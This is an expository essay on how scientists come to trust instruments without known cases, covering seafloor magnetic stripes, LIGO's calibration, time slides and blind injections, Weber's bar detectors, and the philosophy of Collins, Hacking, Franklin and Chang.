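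Doell and Dalrymple (1966), in *Geomagnetic polarity epochs*, corrected both mistakes using six lava domes in New Mexico. They put the latest reversal at about 0.7 million years ago and found a brief normal period at about 0.9 million, which they named the Jaramillo event. With the new dates, the calculated spreading rate at Juan de Fuca became much steadier and almost doubled, to 2.9 centimetres a year. In 1965, Vine and Wilson had reasonably but wrongly trusted the existing reversal dates over the stripes. Vine remarked that they could have predicted the Jaramillo event if they had had more faith in steady spreading.

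### Eltanin-19

During 1965 the research ship *Eltanin* crossed the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge several times with a proton-precession magnetometer. Walter Pitman, a graduate student at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory, plotted the results that December. One profile, from the ship's nineteenth voyage, looked almost the same forwards and backwards, and Pitman said it "hit me like a hammer". Pitman and Heirtzler (1966), in *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge*, printed the profile and its reverse one above the other. Even bumps of less than 50 nanotesla on one side of the ridge had a match on the other, and the symmetry became less exact only about 500 kilometres out. The symmetry Vine and Wilson had found extended to about 100 kilometres, according to *Walter Pitman, magnetic anomalies, seafloor spreading, and the geologic time scale*, Malinverno's essay in Pitman's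 memory.

Under the hypothesis of Vine, Matthews and Morley, the stripes on the two sides of a ridge should match because both sides are halves of the same crust. None of Mason and Raff's three structures gave any reason for them to match.

Pitman and James Heirtzler then compared the profile with the dates of the magnetic field's reversals. They had to choose only one number, the spreading rate, to turn dates into distances. A rate of 4.5 centimetres a year lined up the central stripe and the next four on each side with the known periods of normal field. The table shows the dates they used multiplied by this rate, and by the slower rate of 1 centimetre a year that Vine had found for the Reykjanes Ridge, south-west of Iceland.

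| Normal field (million years ago) | Distance from the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge at 4.5 cm a year | Distance from the Reykjanes Ridge at 1 cm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.70 | 0–32 km | 0–7 km |
| 0.90–0.95 (Jaramillo) | 41–43 km | 9–9.5 km |
| 1.80–1.95 | 81–88 km | 18–19.5 km |
| 2.40–3.00 | 108–135 km | 24–30 km |
| 3.20–3.40 | 144–153 km | 32–34 km |

The fit did require some adjustment. To reproduce the height of the central peak, Pitman and Heirtzler had to assume that the rock there was twice as magnetic as the rest, and they said the reason was not yet clear. Vine's explanation was that later lava, often with the opposite magnetisation, had contaminated the older blocks. The adjustment changed the height of the peak but not the positions of the stripes.

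The dated record of reversals went back only 3.4 million years. For older crust, Pitman and Heirtzler placed normal and reversed blocks to fit the profile, and assumed steady spreading to date reversals back to 10 million years. A good match with that profile would have meant little, since they had built the model from it. So they shrank the whole model horizontally by a factor of 4.5 and compared it with profiles that an aircraft had recorded over the Reykjanes Ridge, on the other side of the world. The similarity, which they judged "generally good", especially on the eastern side, is one of the more convincing results in the paper.

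### Working out a spreading rate

The rate for one side of a ridge is the distance from the ridge divided by the age of the crust. Vine worked one out for the Reykjanes Ridge without using stripes. The ocean there extends about 600 kilometres from the ridge to its edge. The oldest volcanic rocks from the time when that ocean presumably began to open are in Scotland and Greenland, and potassium–argon dating of British examples gave an age of about 60 million years. So:

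**600 km ÷ 60 million years = 60 million cm ÷ 60 million years = 1 cm a year**

The crust on the other side moves away equally fast, so the two edges of the ocean separate at about 2 centimetres a year. The stripes near the ridge, which cover only the last 4 million years, gave slightly less than 1 centimetre a year for each side. This agreement depends on the assumption that the volcanoes marked the start of the split, but there was no obvious reason to expect the two rates to match if the stripes were unrelated to spreading.

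Any error in the dates of the reversals causes an error in the calculated spreading rate. Later work moved the latest reversal from 0.70 to 0.78 million years ago and the Jaramillo event to between 0.99 and 1.07 million years ago. These are the ages in *Geomagnetic polarity boundaries*, a table from the international ocean drilling programme (IODP). With the new dates, crust 31.5 kilometres from the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge, at the edge of the central stripe, would have moved at 4.0 centimetres a year instead of 4.5, but the symmetry of the profile would not change.

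### Who objected and what changed their minds

Several of the sceptics were leading experts in marine magnetism. Victor Vacquier, who had helped to develop the airborne fluxgate magnetometer, maintained that ridges had no stripes parallel to the central one. He had been unable to match profiles from different crossings of the Atlantic ridge near the equator. Heirtzler and his colleague Xavier Le Pichon stressed in 1965 that the anomalies became larger and broader far from the ridge, which the hypothesis did not obviously explain. Other geologists pointed out that the stripes off California did not seem to run parallel to any ridge.

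A detailed survey answered Vacquier's objection. In 1963 the US Naval Oceanographic Office had flown 58 parallel lines across the Reykjanes Ridge, and the resulting map showed parallel stripes arranged symmetrically on either side of the central one. Vine could also explain Vacquier's failure. The hypothesis predicts anomalies close to zero for a ridge with that orientation near the equator, so the magnetometer would have recorded mostly background noise. The stripes off California did belong to a ridge, though Vine argued that North America had drifted over part of it. The objection about the distant anomalies was harder to answer. Vine suggested that the field had reversed more often in the last 25 million years than before, making the younger stripes narrower and weaker, but he had little independent evidence for this in 1966.

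Eltanin-19 seems to have done the most to change minds. Heirtzler, who had stressed one of the main difficulties with the hypothesis a year earlier, signed a paper stating that the results strongly supported it. Most of the scientists at Lamont also came to accept the hypothesis, though some reacted badly to the profile at first. Malinverno calls the profile the "smoking gun" that the earlier evidence had lacked. The same profile probably would not have had this effect in 1961, when there were no dates to compare its symmetrical curve with.

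### Checks by other methods

Seafloor sediment also records reversals, because it acquires a weak magnetisation as it settles. Deeper layers in a core are older, so the order of the reversals is clear without any dating. Lava flows rarely provide such a clear order, because the dated samples came from sites around the world and only their potassium–argon ages put them in sequence. In 1966 Neil Opdyke and colleagues at Lamont found the same pattern of reversals in deep-sea cores, including the Jaramillo event, which they discovered independently.

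Lynn Sykes, a Lamont seismologist, tested spreading in 1967 using earthquakes instead of magnetism. In many places a fault separates two segments of a ridge that don't line up. If the fault had broken a single ridge and dragged the pieces apart, the rock on its two sides should still be sliding in the direction of the offset. Wilson had pointed out that if new crust is spreading from both segments, the rock between them must slide the opposite way. Seismometers can distinguish the two cases because an earthquake's first jolt is a push in some directions and a pull in others, depending on which way the rock slid. Sykes found that the rock was sliding in the direction Wilson had predicted. The offsets in Vacquier's stripes therefore did not necessarily mean that the rock had slid 1,185 kilometres, since a ridge may have been in separate pieces from the start.

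The hardest test came from drilling. In March 1968 Heirtzler, Pitman and colleagues used stripes in the South Atlantic to extend the calendar to about 80 million years. They fixed it with a single date, 3.35 million years ago, and assumed that the South Atlantic had spread at a constant rate since the oldest stripe formed. They warned that the possible error in this could not be overemphasised. The warning was justified, because they were extrapolating to about 24 times the age they had measured.

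Later that year the drilling ship *Glomar Challenger* drilled holes down to the volcanic crust at different distances from the South Atlantic ridge. Palaeontologists dated the lowest sediment in each hole from its fossils, a method that uses neither magnetism nor a spreading rate. This sediment was older farther from the ridge, and its ages matched those predicted from the stripes to within a few million years.

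## Gravitational-wave interferometers and planted signals

People could check a telescope by walking up to what it showed, and Mason and Raff could check their magnetometer against another one on shore, but the physicists who built gravitational-wave detectors had no similar check. Albert Einstein predicted these waves, which briefly stretch and squeeze space, in 1916. There was no confirmed direct detection of one until 2015. Joseph Weber claimed detections around 1970, but other groups failed to reproduce them.

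The physicists had no confirmed wave to test a detector on, so they pushed the detectors' mirrors to imitate one. They also could not record data that was certain to contain no waves, because nothing blocks gravitational waves, so they deliberately shifted one detector's timestamps relative to another's.

### Measuring a change smaller than a proton

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. In each, a laser beam splits in two and travels down two arms at right angles, each 4 kilometres long. Mirrors send the light back, and the returning beams nearly cancel where they meet. A passing gravitational wave lengthens one arm while it shortens the other, then does the reverse. This changes how completely the beams cancel, and therefore how much light reaches a sensor.

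Physicists describe the strength of a wave by its strain, h, which is the difference it makes between the two arms divided by the length of an arm, L. The first wave that LIGO detected had a peak strain of about 10⁻²¹, so:

**ΔL = h × L = 10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m**

This is roughly 1/400 of the width of a proton. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott, 2016) describes how LIGO made such a small change measurable. The light bounces back and forth in each arm, which multiplies the wave's effect on it by about 300. The 40-kilogram mirrors hang from four-stage pendulums on platforms that counteract the shaking of the ground. Together, the pendulums and platforms reduce the shaking that reaches the mirrors by a factor of more than 10 billion at frequencies above 10 hertz.

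### Pushing the mirrors with light

To calibrate the detector, physicists move a mirror by a known amount and see what the detector reads. They do this with a second laser, because light pushes very slightly on anything that reflects it. If the laser's power rises and falls f times a second, the mirror swings by a distance x, for which *The Advanced Virgo Photon Calibrators* (2020) gives a formula equivalent to:

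**x = 2P cos θ ÷ (c × m × (2πf)²)**

Here P is the size of the power variation, θ the angle at which the beam strikes the mirror, c the speed of light and m the mirror's mass. For a 40-kilogram mirror, a variation of a hundredth of a watt at 100 hertz produces a displacement of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, as much as the first detected wave did. This calculation doesn't require any previous detection of a gravitational wave.

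*The Advanced LIGO Photon Calibrators* (Karki, Tuyenbayev and colleagues, 2016) reports that the method is accurate to better than 1%. *Search for Gravitational Wave Bursts from Soft Gamma Repeaters* (2009) describes how it had already exposed two discrepancies in an older calibration of the original LIGO detectors, which used coils to move the mirrors. The method's main weakness is measuring the laser power. LIGO took its power standard from the US national measurement institute, but different countries' standards disagreed by a few per cent, according to *Improving the absolute accuracy of the gravitational wave detectors* (2018). This could make the estimated distance to a source wrong by a similar amount, but it could hardly produce a false signal.

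The laser pushes on the mirror, whereas a gravitational wave changes the distance between mirrors without pushing on them. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) say in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* that physicists understand the resulting difference well and that it matters only at high frequencies. Physicists know this from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, not from a test with a real wave.

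### Counting coincidences that cannot be real

Each detector records many sudden bursts of noise, called glitches. Most have local causes, so physicists look for signals that appear at both sites. Gravitational waves travel at the speed of light and take at most 10 milliseconds to pass between the sites. LIGO's main search allowed 15 milliseconds because the arrival of a weak signal is hard to time exactly.

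Unrelated glitches will occasionally fall within 15 milliseconds of each other by chance. Physicists use time slides to find out how often this happens. They take real data from both detectors and shift one detector's clock by 0.1 seconds, much longer than any wave needs to cross between the sites. A wave can no longer appear at both sites at the same time, so any remaining matches are accidents. They count these, shift by another 0.1 seconds, and count again. Each shift works like a new recording of the same length, with the same kinds of glitches but no matches caused by a wave.

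The first detection came from a search of 16 days of data. Sixteen days contain about 13.8 million steps of 0.1 seconds, so the shifted recordings add up to:

**13.8 million × 16 days ≈ 221 million days ≈ 606,000 years**

The exact figure was 608,000 years, according to Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *GW150914*. No accidental match in all that time was as strong as the candidate. The search had sorted possible signals into three classes, which gave noise three chances to produce a strong match, so the physicists divided by three:

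**608,000 years ÷ 3 ≈ 203,000 years**

They therefore reported that noise would produce such a strong event less than once in 203,000 years, and that the chance of it doing so in the 16 days they searched was less than 1 in 5 million. Both figures are upper limits set by the amount of background they could make from 16 days of data, so a louder signal would have given the same figures.

The one serious weakness of time slides is that they assume the noise at the two sites is unrelated. If a magnetic storm disturbed both detectors at once, shifting one clock would separate the two disturbances, and the count of chance coincidences would be too low. LIGO therefore surrounds its detectors with seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors. Its physicists produced vibrations, sounds and magnetic fields to measure how strongly the detectors responded. From these tests, they calculated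 that the disturbances the sensors recorded during the first detection could explain at most 6% of the signal.

### The Equinox event

LIGO's physicists routinely planted signals by pushing the mirrors, and marked the times so that nobody mistook them for discoveries. This tested the detectors and the software, but not how hundreds of researchers would behave if they thought they might have made a historic discovery. In 2007, LIGO and Virgo, a European detector near Pisa, agreed to let a small team secretly plant signals in LIGO's data. The analysts knew only that the data might contain one or more fakes.

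Late on 21 September 2007, local time at Hanford (the 22nd in Europe), the LIGO detectors recorded a short burst at about 110 hertz, which became known as the Equinox event. One of three search programs flagged it, a second found nothing unusual, and the third did not cover frequencies that low.

A year later, the physicists were still undecided. Blackburn (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Follow up of the Equinox Event*, prepared for a meeting in Amsterdam. Nobody had found an instrumental cause, and the detectors' readings matched unusually well. But the burst resembled ordinary low-frequency noise, and one of the Hanford detectors had recorded a worrying number of weak glitches around the same time. If noise were ever to fool them, Blackburn wrote, "it would probably look like this!" He concluded that the event was very interesting but not a detection beyond reasonable doubt.

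Time slides showed that noise produced an equally strong event about once in 43 years. The teams' searches together covered 5.1 years of data, so there was roughly a 10% chance (5.1/43 ≈ 0.12) that one of them would turn up such an event by accident. The collaborations considered this too high to confirm the event, but they did not rule it out either, according to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010). In *Gravity's Ghost* (2011), the sociologist Harry Collins describes watching them argue about it for 18 months.

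The event was a planted signal. The program that found it had reconstructed its shape accurately, but the physicists had declined to announce it. For a yes-or-no instrument, this would count as a miss. Their decision was probably sensible, because a rule that accepted events with a 10% chance of arising by accident would soon have produced a false discovery.

The secret team had also planted a second signal, which imitated a small black hole and a neutron star (the very dense remnant of a collapsed star) spiralling together. Earthquakes near Sumatra happened to be shaking the Livingston detector at the time, so the software excluded that period and the signal never reached the main list of candidates. The analysts planned to check the excluded periods for anything exceptionally strong, but somebody revealed the planted signals before they did. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact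 Binary Coalescence* (2010) says that the analysts would probably have pursued the signal. They found it easily afterwards, when they already knew it was there.

### The Big Dog

On 16 September 2010 both LIGO sites recorded a much clearer signal, which rose in pitch like the chirp that theorists expect from two merging stars or black holes. Scientists on duty noticed it almost at once. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they called it the Big Dog. They asked astronomers at several telescopes to look there for an afterglow, but the astronomers found none.

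The analysts worked on the signal for six months without knowing whether it was real. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, one of them compared this to bidding $100 million for a painting that might be a forgery. LIGO argued in a talk (2017) that the uncertainty was useful because it gave everyone a reason to question their view, whether they hoped for a discovery or assumed the signal was fake.

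*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) explains how the analysts estimated the false-alarm rate. With the usual 100 time slides, they could show only that noise produced a match as strong as the Big Dog less than once in 23 years. So they took four months of data and shifted one detector's record against the other's by every possible multiple of 5 seconds, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of background. Five accidental matches were at least as strong as the Big Dog. All five paired the Big Dog's signal at Hanford with a glitch at Livingston, but the analysts counted them to be cautious, which gave a rate of once in 40,000 years. Allowing for six categories of event raised the rate to once in 7,000 years.

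They also had to deal with a loud glitch at Livingston nine seconds before the end of the signal. Livingston had 10 to 30 glitches of this type a day. The signal spent less than four seconds in LIGO's most sensitive frequency range, so the two did not overlap, and a reanalysis without the glitch indicated that they were unrelated.

The collaborations wrote a paper announcing the first direct detection of gravitational waves, based on a planted signal nicknamed the Big Dog. An internal committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to publish. They learned that the signal was fake on 14 March 2011, when LIGO's director, Jay Marx, opened an envelope in front of 300 people in Arcadia, California, and another 100 watching by video.

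The envelope also appeared to show that the analysts had misidentified the source. Their paper described two black holes, but the secret team had meant to plant a black hole and a neutron star, in a different part of the sky. Within hours the analysts found that the mistakes were in the planting. According to LIGO, the secret team had used old software with an outdated waveform model and a sign error that flipped the signal at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for both, they recovered the correct source. Their results were good enough to expose the errors, but a planted signal is a known case only if somebody has checked what was planted.

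### Signals that nobody thought to plant

The Big Dog had a shape the analysts were looking for. In the main search, a program compares the data with a large set of waveforms calculated from general relativity, called templates, and scores how well each one fits. It also lowers the scores of loud events whose shape does not fit. This makes the search very sensitive to expected signals and much less sensitive to others. The team that planted the Big Dog had calculated its waveform from the same theory, though with an older approximation. Finding it therefore could not show that the search would recognise something the theory had left out.

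LIGO also runs searches that do not use templates and so assume less about the signal. One of these picked up the Big Dog, but noise was estimated to produce a similar event once in 3.27 years. The threshold for a detection was once in 8 years, according to slides from a 2011 seminar at ICRR, the University of Tokyo's cosmic ray institute. The Big Dog therefore did not qualify as a detection in this search, although it was nearly certain in the template search.

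Physicists test the template-free searches by adding artificial signals, such as brief pulses, fading tones and bursts of random noise. These signals cover a wide range of frequencies and durations, but somebody still has to think of each shape. The same limit applies when AI researchers inject known concepts into a model's activations. LIGO warned in its account of the Big Dog that the first real signal might be something nobody had anticipated.

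### September 2015

A signal reached LIGO's Livingston detector at 09:50:45 UTC on 14 September 2015, shortly after LIGO finished a major upgrade, and reached the Hanford detector 6.9 milliseconds later. A template-free search reported it within three minutes. The signal's frequency rose from 35 to 250 hertz in about 0.2 seconds, and *The basic physics of the binary black hole merger GW150914* (2016) notes that the signal was visible in the filtered data without a waveform model.

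The template search gave a false-alarm rate of at most once in 203,000 years, and the template-free search gave once in 22,500 years. The analysts had set up the template search using earlier data and froze its settings when the signal appeared, so they could not adjust it to favour the candidate. They did not claim a second, weaker candidate from 12 October as a detection. Its false-alarm rate was once in 2.3 years, which meant a 2% chance that noise would produce such a signal during the search.

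The best match was a merger of two black holes, with masses about 36 and 29 times the Sun's, some 1.3 billion light years away. Much of this can be inferred without a detailed template. The way the signal's frequency rose implied a total mass of at least 70 Suns as measured on Earth (the expansion of the universe makes the masses look larger). The frequency at the peak implied that the objects orbited each other 75 times a second, which would put them only about 350 kilometres apart. Two neutron stars would fit in that space but be far too light. A black hole and a neutron star would need such a large combined mass that they would merge at a much lower frequency.

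After the Big Dog, many people first thought that somebody had planted the signal. In LIGO's *New Territory*, one LIGO scientist remembers assuming that a colleague had planted it and forgotten to mark it. When the colleague denied this, the scientist concluded that the secret team must have run a test without warning, but nobody on that team had. Biwer and colleagues confirm that there were no blind injections during that observing run, and LIGO had no plans for any more.

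LIGO also had to consider an accident or a hoax. A LIGO instrument report describes checks of the timing system and the code running in the control computers, and a search for anything that might have moved the mirrors by mistake. A separate LIGO technical note on "rogue injections" analyzes how the detector's control system responds when somebody pushes a mirror. A hoaxer would have had to imitate a wave at two sites and hide the traces from the about 100,000 channels that record the state of each detector and its controls. A hoax is hard to rule out completely, but it became much less plausible when LIGO detected a second merger on 26 December 2015.

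### The Copenhagen objection

The most prominent criticism came from James Creswell, Andrew Jackson and colleagues at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, in *On the Time Lags of the LIGO Signals* (2017). They subtracted the merger's waveform from LIGO's published data. If the waveform was right, only noise should have remained, and the noise at Hanford should have been unrelated to the noise at Livingston. Instead, they found that what remained at the two sites matched best when they shifted one site's data by about 7 milliseconds, the same delay as in the signal.

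This was an important objection because time slides assume that the detectors' noise is unrelated. If the detectors shared noise with the same delay as the signal, the figure of 203,000 years would mean much less. But subtracting a slightly wrong waveform would produce the same pattern, because it would leave a little of the real signal at both sites, with the same delay.

Ian Harry, a LIGO physicist, repeated parts of the analysis that summer and argued that some of the reported correlations came from how the Copenhagen group had processed the data. In a fuller reply in 2019, Alex Nielsen and colleagues noted that the published leftovers came from an illustration in the discovery paper, for which LIGO had subtracted a waveform consistent with the merger but not the best-fitting one. When they subtracted the best-fitting waveform and compared the result with ordinary stretches of LIGO data,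 they found no significant correlation. This seems to answer the objection. The Copenhagen group could raise the objection, and others could check it, only because LIGO had released the data.

### Confirmation from ordinary telescopes

The discovery still depended entirely on interferometers until 17 August 2017, when LIGO and Virgo detected two neutron stars merging. About 1.7 seconds later, NASA's Fermi satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays. Data from LIGO's two detectors and Virgo's one narrowed the source to a small patch of sky, and within 11 hours astronomers using a telescope in Chile found a new point of light there, in a galaxy about 130 million light years away. Astronomers at dozens of other observatories then watched it fade.

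A loud glitch had hit Livingston about a second before this merger, and one had also preceded the Big Dog. This time a satellite and many telescopes, which do not share LIGO's noise, software or staff, had seen the same event, so nobody had to rely on an argument about overlap. They could not have confirmed the 2015 detection this way, because merging black holes are not expected to give off light.

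The catalogue that LIGO, Virgo and the Japanese detector KAGRA published in 2025 lists 218 candidates up to January 2024. It includes candidates that the analysts think are more likely than not to be real, so some of the weaker ones are probably noise. Some signals are much clearer. A merger detected in January 2025, after the period the catalogue covers, stood out from the noise about three times as strongly as the first detection. By the end of the observing run in November 2025, the detectors had recorded more than 300 candidates, including preliminary ones. All the confirmed signals fit mergers of black holes or neutron stars, the sources that the templates describe. Either other kinds of source are too rare or too faint for these detectors, or the searches are missing them.

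## Philosophical accounts of when an instrument can be trusted

LIGO's physicists agreed that a push on a mirror could stand in for a gravitational wave when they tested their detectors. Physicists had no such agreement in the early 1970s, when Joseph Weber was reporting waves that nobody else could find. In 1972 Harry Collins began interviewing the physicists involved, and he came to think that experiments alone could not settle the dispute. They needed a good detector to learn whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, but a good detector was one that gave the right result, and they could not know the right result without knowing whether the waves were there. Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, calls this circle the experimenters' regress.

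The circle often causes no trouble. Collins also studied a physicist who struggled to build two lasers of a new type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* recounts that everyone agreed a working laser of this type could vaporise concrete, so nobody disputed when he had succeeded. Weber had no such agreed test for his detector.

### Weber's waves

Weber, at the University of Maryland, hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum, cushioned it against vibration, and attached crystals that turned any movement into an electrical signal. A passing gravitational wave should make the bar ring very faintly, but so would heat or a local disturbance. He therefore ran two bars in different places and looked for peaks that appeared in both. He also compared the two records with a delay between them, an early version of LIGO's time slides.

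In 1969 Weber claimed about seven peaks a day, according to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar slides on Collins's book. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, by the physicist and historian Allan Franklin (2010), puts Weber's rate at about 1,000 times what physicists expected from general relativity. At seven a day, Weber would have passed 300 events in about six weeks, whereas LIGO and its partners took about ten years to reach that number with far more sensitive detectors.

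Six other groups looked for the waves and found none. Weber criticised all six experiments, and physicists who disbelieved Weber criticised five of them. Building a detector takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so finding nothing could mean either that there were no waves or that the detector was poor. Weber and the other groups could even all have been right, if the waves occurred only at frequencies that his bars responded to and theirs did not.

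Collins asked physicists how they decided whom to believe. Their reasons included the size of a group's laboratory, the prestige of its university, its style of presenting results, and nationality. Collins inferred that they had no scientific criteria that could settle the question. Feiten objects that this does not follow, since people who use bad reasons may also have good ones.

According to Collins, the dispute ended around 1975 largely because one critic, Richard Garwin (whom Collins at first called only "Q"), set out to end it. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no waves "would have just sunk without trace", so they wrote a forceful one. Collins (1981) writes in *Son of Seven Sexes* that this seemed to prompt others to say outright that their own ambiguous results counted against Weber.

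### What the calibration pulses could settle

Some of the critics had tested their detectors by giving the bars small electrical kicks of known energy. They persuaded Weber to do the same, and his detector appeared no more sensitive than theirs. The two sides differed partly in how they extracted signals from the data. The critics' linear algorithm found the test pulses well, but Weber's nonlinear one did not.

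Weber accepted that the linear algorithm was better at finding short pulses. But over long periods of his own data, his algorithm found a strong excess of matches and the linear one found almost nothing. He concluded that real gravitational waves must last longer than the test pulses, so he did not count the failed calibration against his algorithm.

Collins argues that calibration always assumes that the test signal acts on the instrument as the real one would. Hardly anybody notices this assumption with a voltmeter, because known and unknown voltages act on it in the same way. Gravitational-wave detectors like Weber's were calibrated with electrical kicks, but nobody had a known gravitational wave to compare them with. One physicist objected that a kick at one end of a bar-shaped detector is not equivalent to a wave acting on all of it, and tried disturbing the detector with the gravity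 of a small rotating bar. Collins says Weber could have rejected this test too, because a mass spinning nearby pulls on the detector without sending a wave through it. In Collins's view, Weber weakened his own case by accepting the electrical kicks at all. The kicks helped to end the argument over Weber's claimed detections because both sides had agreed to be bound by the results, which Collins calls "control on interpretation".

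### Franklin's case that the evidence was enough

Franklin thinks the critics won on evidence, and the best of this evidence does not depend on the test pulses. The critics ran Weber's own algorithm on their own data and found nothing. If real waves were long and his algorithm was good at finding long waves, it should have found some. The British physicist Ronald Drever also searched specifically for longer pulses and found none.

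Weber's analysis had other faults. He admitted that a programming error had created false matches between his detectors. Garwin and his colleague James Levine showed in a simulation that an analyst could produce a signal from noise by repeatedly adjusting the threshold for detecting one. Weber also reported matches between two detectors in data recorded four hours apart.

The last of these seems the most damaging. A gravitational wave crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second, so Weber had accidentally carried out a time slide and found a signal where there could not be one. This exposed false positives without anyone having to know what a real wave looked like. Sensitivity was harder to measure because it required a stand-in for a wave. Collins's objection therefore applies to the claim that the critics would have seen Weber's waves, but much less to the claim that Weber's matches were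 unreliable.

Weber answered some of the criticism in 1976. To show that he had not picked a favourable threshold, he presented data with more matches than chance would produce at a range of thresholds. Nobody answered him in print. Franklin takes the silence as a sign that Weber had lost all credibility on the detection of gravitational waves. The silence also fits Collins's account, in which the community stopped debating Weber's claims before it had answered all his arguments.

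Franklin and Collins have since moved closer to agreement. Franklin concedes that the case is unusual, because physicists normally have little trouble showing that a test signal is adequate. Collins denies ever saying that the critics were irrational. Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* quotes a joint 2016 publication in which Collins accepts that criteria like Franklin's are necessary but says they are not sufficient "where dispute runs deep".

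When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in September 2015, Collins decided within days that it was "the real thing". But in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), he still maintains that a sociologist should not explain physicists' belief in the waves by saying that the waves exist. This is a rule about how to study scientists, and it gives no reason to doubt LIGO.

### Hacking's microscopes

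The philosopher Ian Hacking asked in 1981 whether people really see through a microscope. A biologist cannot check a microscope's image against an unaided view of the cell, but in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking gave several reasons for trusting microscopes.

One is that physically different microscopes show the same thing. Small dark dots known as dense bodies appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons, and also under a fluorescence microscope, which records light that the sample gives off. Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if two such different processes produced the same false pattern. Suppose a biologist divides the view into 100 squares and each microscope shows dots in five of them. If the dots were unrelated artifacts scattered at random, the chance that the second microscope would pick the same five squares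 is:

**1 ÷ (number of ways to choose 5 squares from 100) = 1 ÷ 75,287,520**

The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. If the same chemical treatment created the dots in both samples, both microscopes would show the dots correctly, but the biologist would still be wrong about the living cell.

Hacking also described tiny metal grids that microscopists use to find their place on a sample. A manufacturer draws a large grid with a letter in each square, shrinks it photographically until nobody can read it, and deposits metal in the same pattern. The letters are legible again under several kinds of microscope. If the shrinking had gone wrong, all of these microscopes would have to be producing the manufacturer's letters by accident.

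The grid, like the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained, is a known case that people made because they could not find one. It shows that a microscope reproduces small shapes in metal, but a platelet is soft and nearly transparent, and nobody drew its contents beforehand. The grid differs from a platelet much as Galileo's paper circles differed from a star.

Hacking's remaining argument is that intervening on a specimen can support trust in the instrument. If a biologist injects fluid into a cell and the cell swells under the microscope, this supports both the microscope and the belief that the thing in view is a cell. The test doesn't require a known case of the disputed structure, but it does require a way to change the structure and an idea of what the change should look like. Astronomers could not test the telescope this way because they could not move Jupiter's moons.

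### Franklin's strategies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, accepts Hacking's arguments but calls them incomplete, since scientists may have only one kind of instrument and no way to intervene. Franklin has collected other strategies from the history of physics. Boyd gives a version of the list with ten entries:

1. Calibrate the apparatus on something known. A new spectrometer, which splits light into its wavelengths, should reproduce the familiar lines of hydrogen.
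2. Reproduce an expected artifact. If chemists dissolve a sample in oil, its spectrum should include the oil's.
3. Eliminate other explanations. Scientists who reported electrical discharges in Saturn's rings first ruled out faulty data transmission, lightning and dust.
4. Use the results themselves. Robert Millikan watched the charge on oil drops change more than a thousand times, always by a multiple of the same amount, which a fault would hardly produce.
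5. Explain the result with a well-supported theory. Two experiments put the mass of a new particle, the W boson, at about 81 and 80 units, and theory had predicted about 82.
6. Use an apparatus that depends on a well-supported theory. Radio astronomers trust their telescopes partly because they trust the physics of radio waves.
7. Use statistics. Particle physicists raised their standard for a discovery when they realised how many graphs they were searching.
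8. Intervene. A stained cell should change colour under the microscope.
9. Get independent confirmation. Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 both recorded the discharges at Saturn.
10. Analyse the data blind. LIGO froze its search settings in 2015 before analysing its candidate.

The numbers behind the seventh strategy explain why the physicists changed their standard. They looked for bumps in graphs and at first accepted any that stood three standard deviations above the background, where a standard deviation is a measure of ordinary random scatter. Noise has a 0.27% chance of producing a bump that large at any one point on a graph. At 1,000 points:

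**1,000 × 0.0027 = 2.7 false bumps**

At four standard deviations, the chance of a false bump falls to 0.0064%, or 0.064 per 1,000 points. Physicists could calculate this without having seen the particle they were looking for.

Franklin does not offer these strategies as rules, and physicists have followed many of them and still been wrong. Boyd would rank them. In Boyd's view, researchers always need calibration, an adequate understanding of the apparatus and an account of the likely errors. Independent confirmation and blind analysis are desirable, while intervention and the reproduction of artifacts are optional.

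Most of the strategies can still help when there is no known case of the disputed kind, but they are better at showing that a reading is not an artifact than at showing what it means. In 1970, Vera Rubin and Kent Ford found that the outer parts of galaxies rotate unexpectedly fast. Astronomers could accept the measurement without an established theory to explain it, and only later interpreted it as a sign of dark matter.

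### Thermometers without a true temperature

Calibration on a test signal also requires some way of knowing what the test signal is. LIGO's calibration depended on a national standard for laser power, and somebody had to check that standard with other instruments. Boyd, following the philosopher Uljana Feest, distinguishes this chain of instruments from the circle that Collins described inside a single experiment. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang traced one such chain back to its beginning.

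Early thermometer makers marked the level of a liquid at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between the two marks into 100 equal parts. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms. To check this, they would have needed to compare its expansion with the true temperature, which they could only have measured with a thermometer they already trusted. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination, and Chang calls it the problem of nomic measurement.

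A thermometer's reading depends on the liquid inside it. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, an alcohol one marked in the same way reads about 44, and one filled with water about 26. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which liquid expanded most evenly until people chose one as the standard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. But scientists later replaced their standards with ones they considered more accurate, which would make little sense if the choice were purely arbitrary.

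In the 18th century, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the true midpoint between two temperatures by mixing equal amounts of hot and cold water. The mixture's temperature should be halfway between the two, and mercury thermometers gave the closest reading. But the method assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature, which De Luc could not have checked without a good thermometer.

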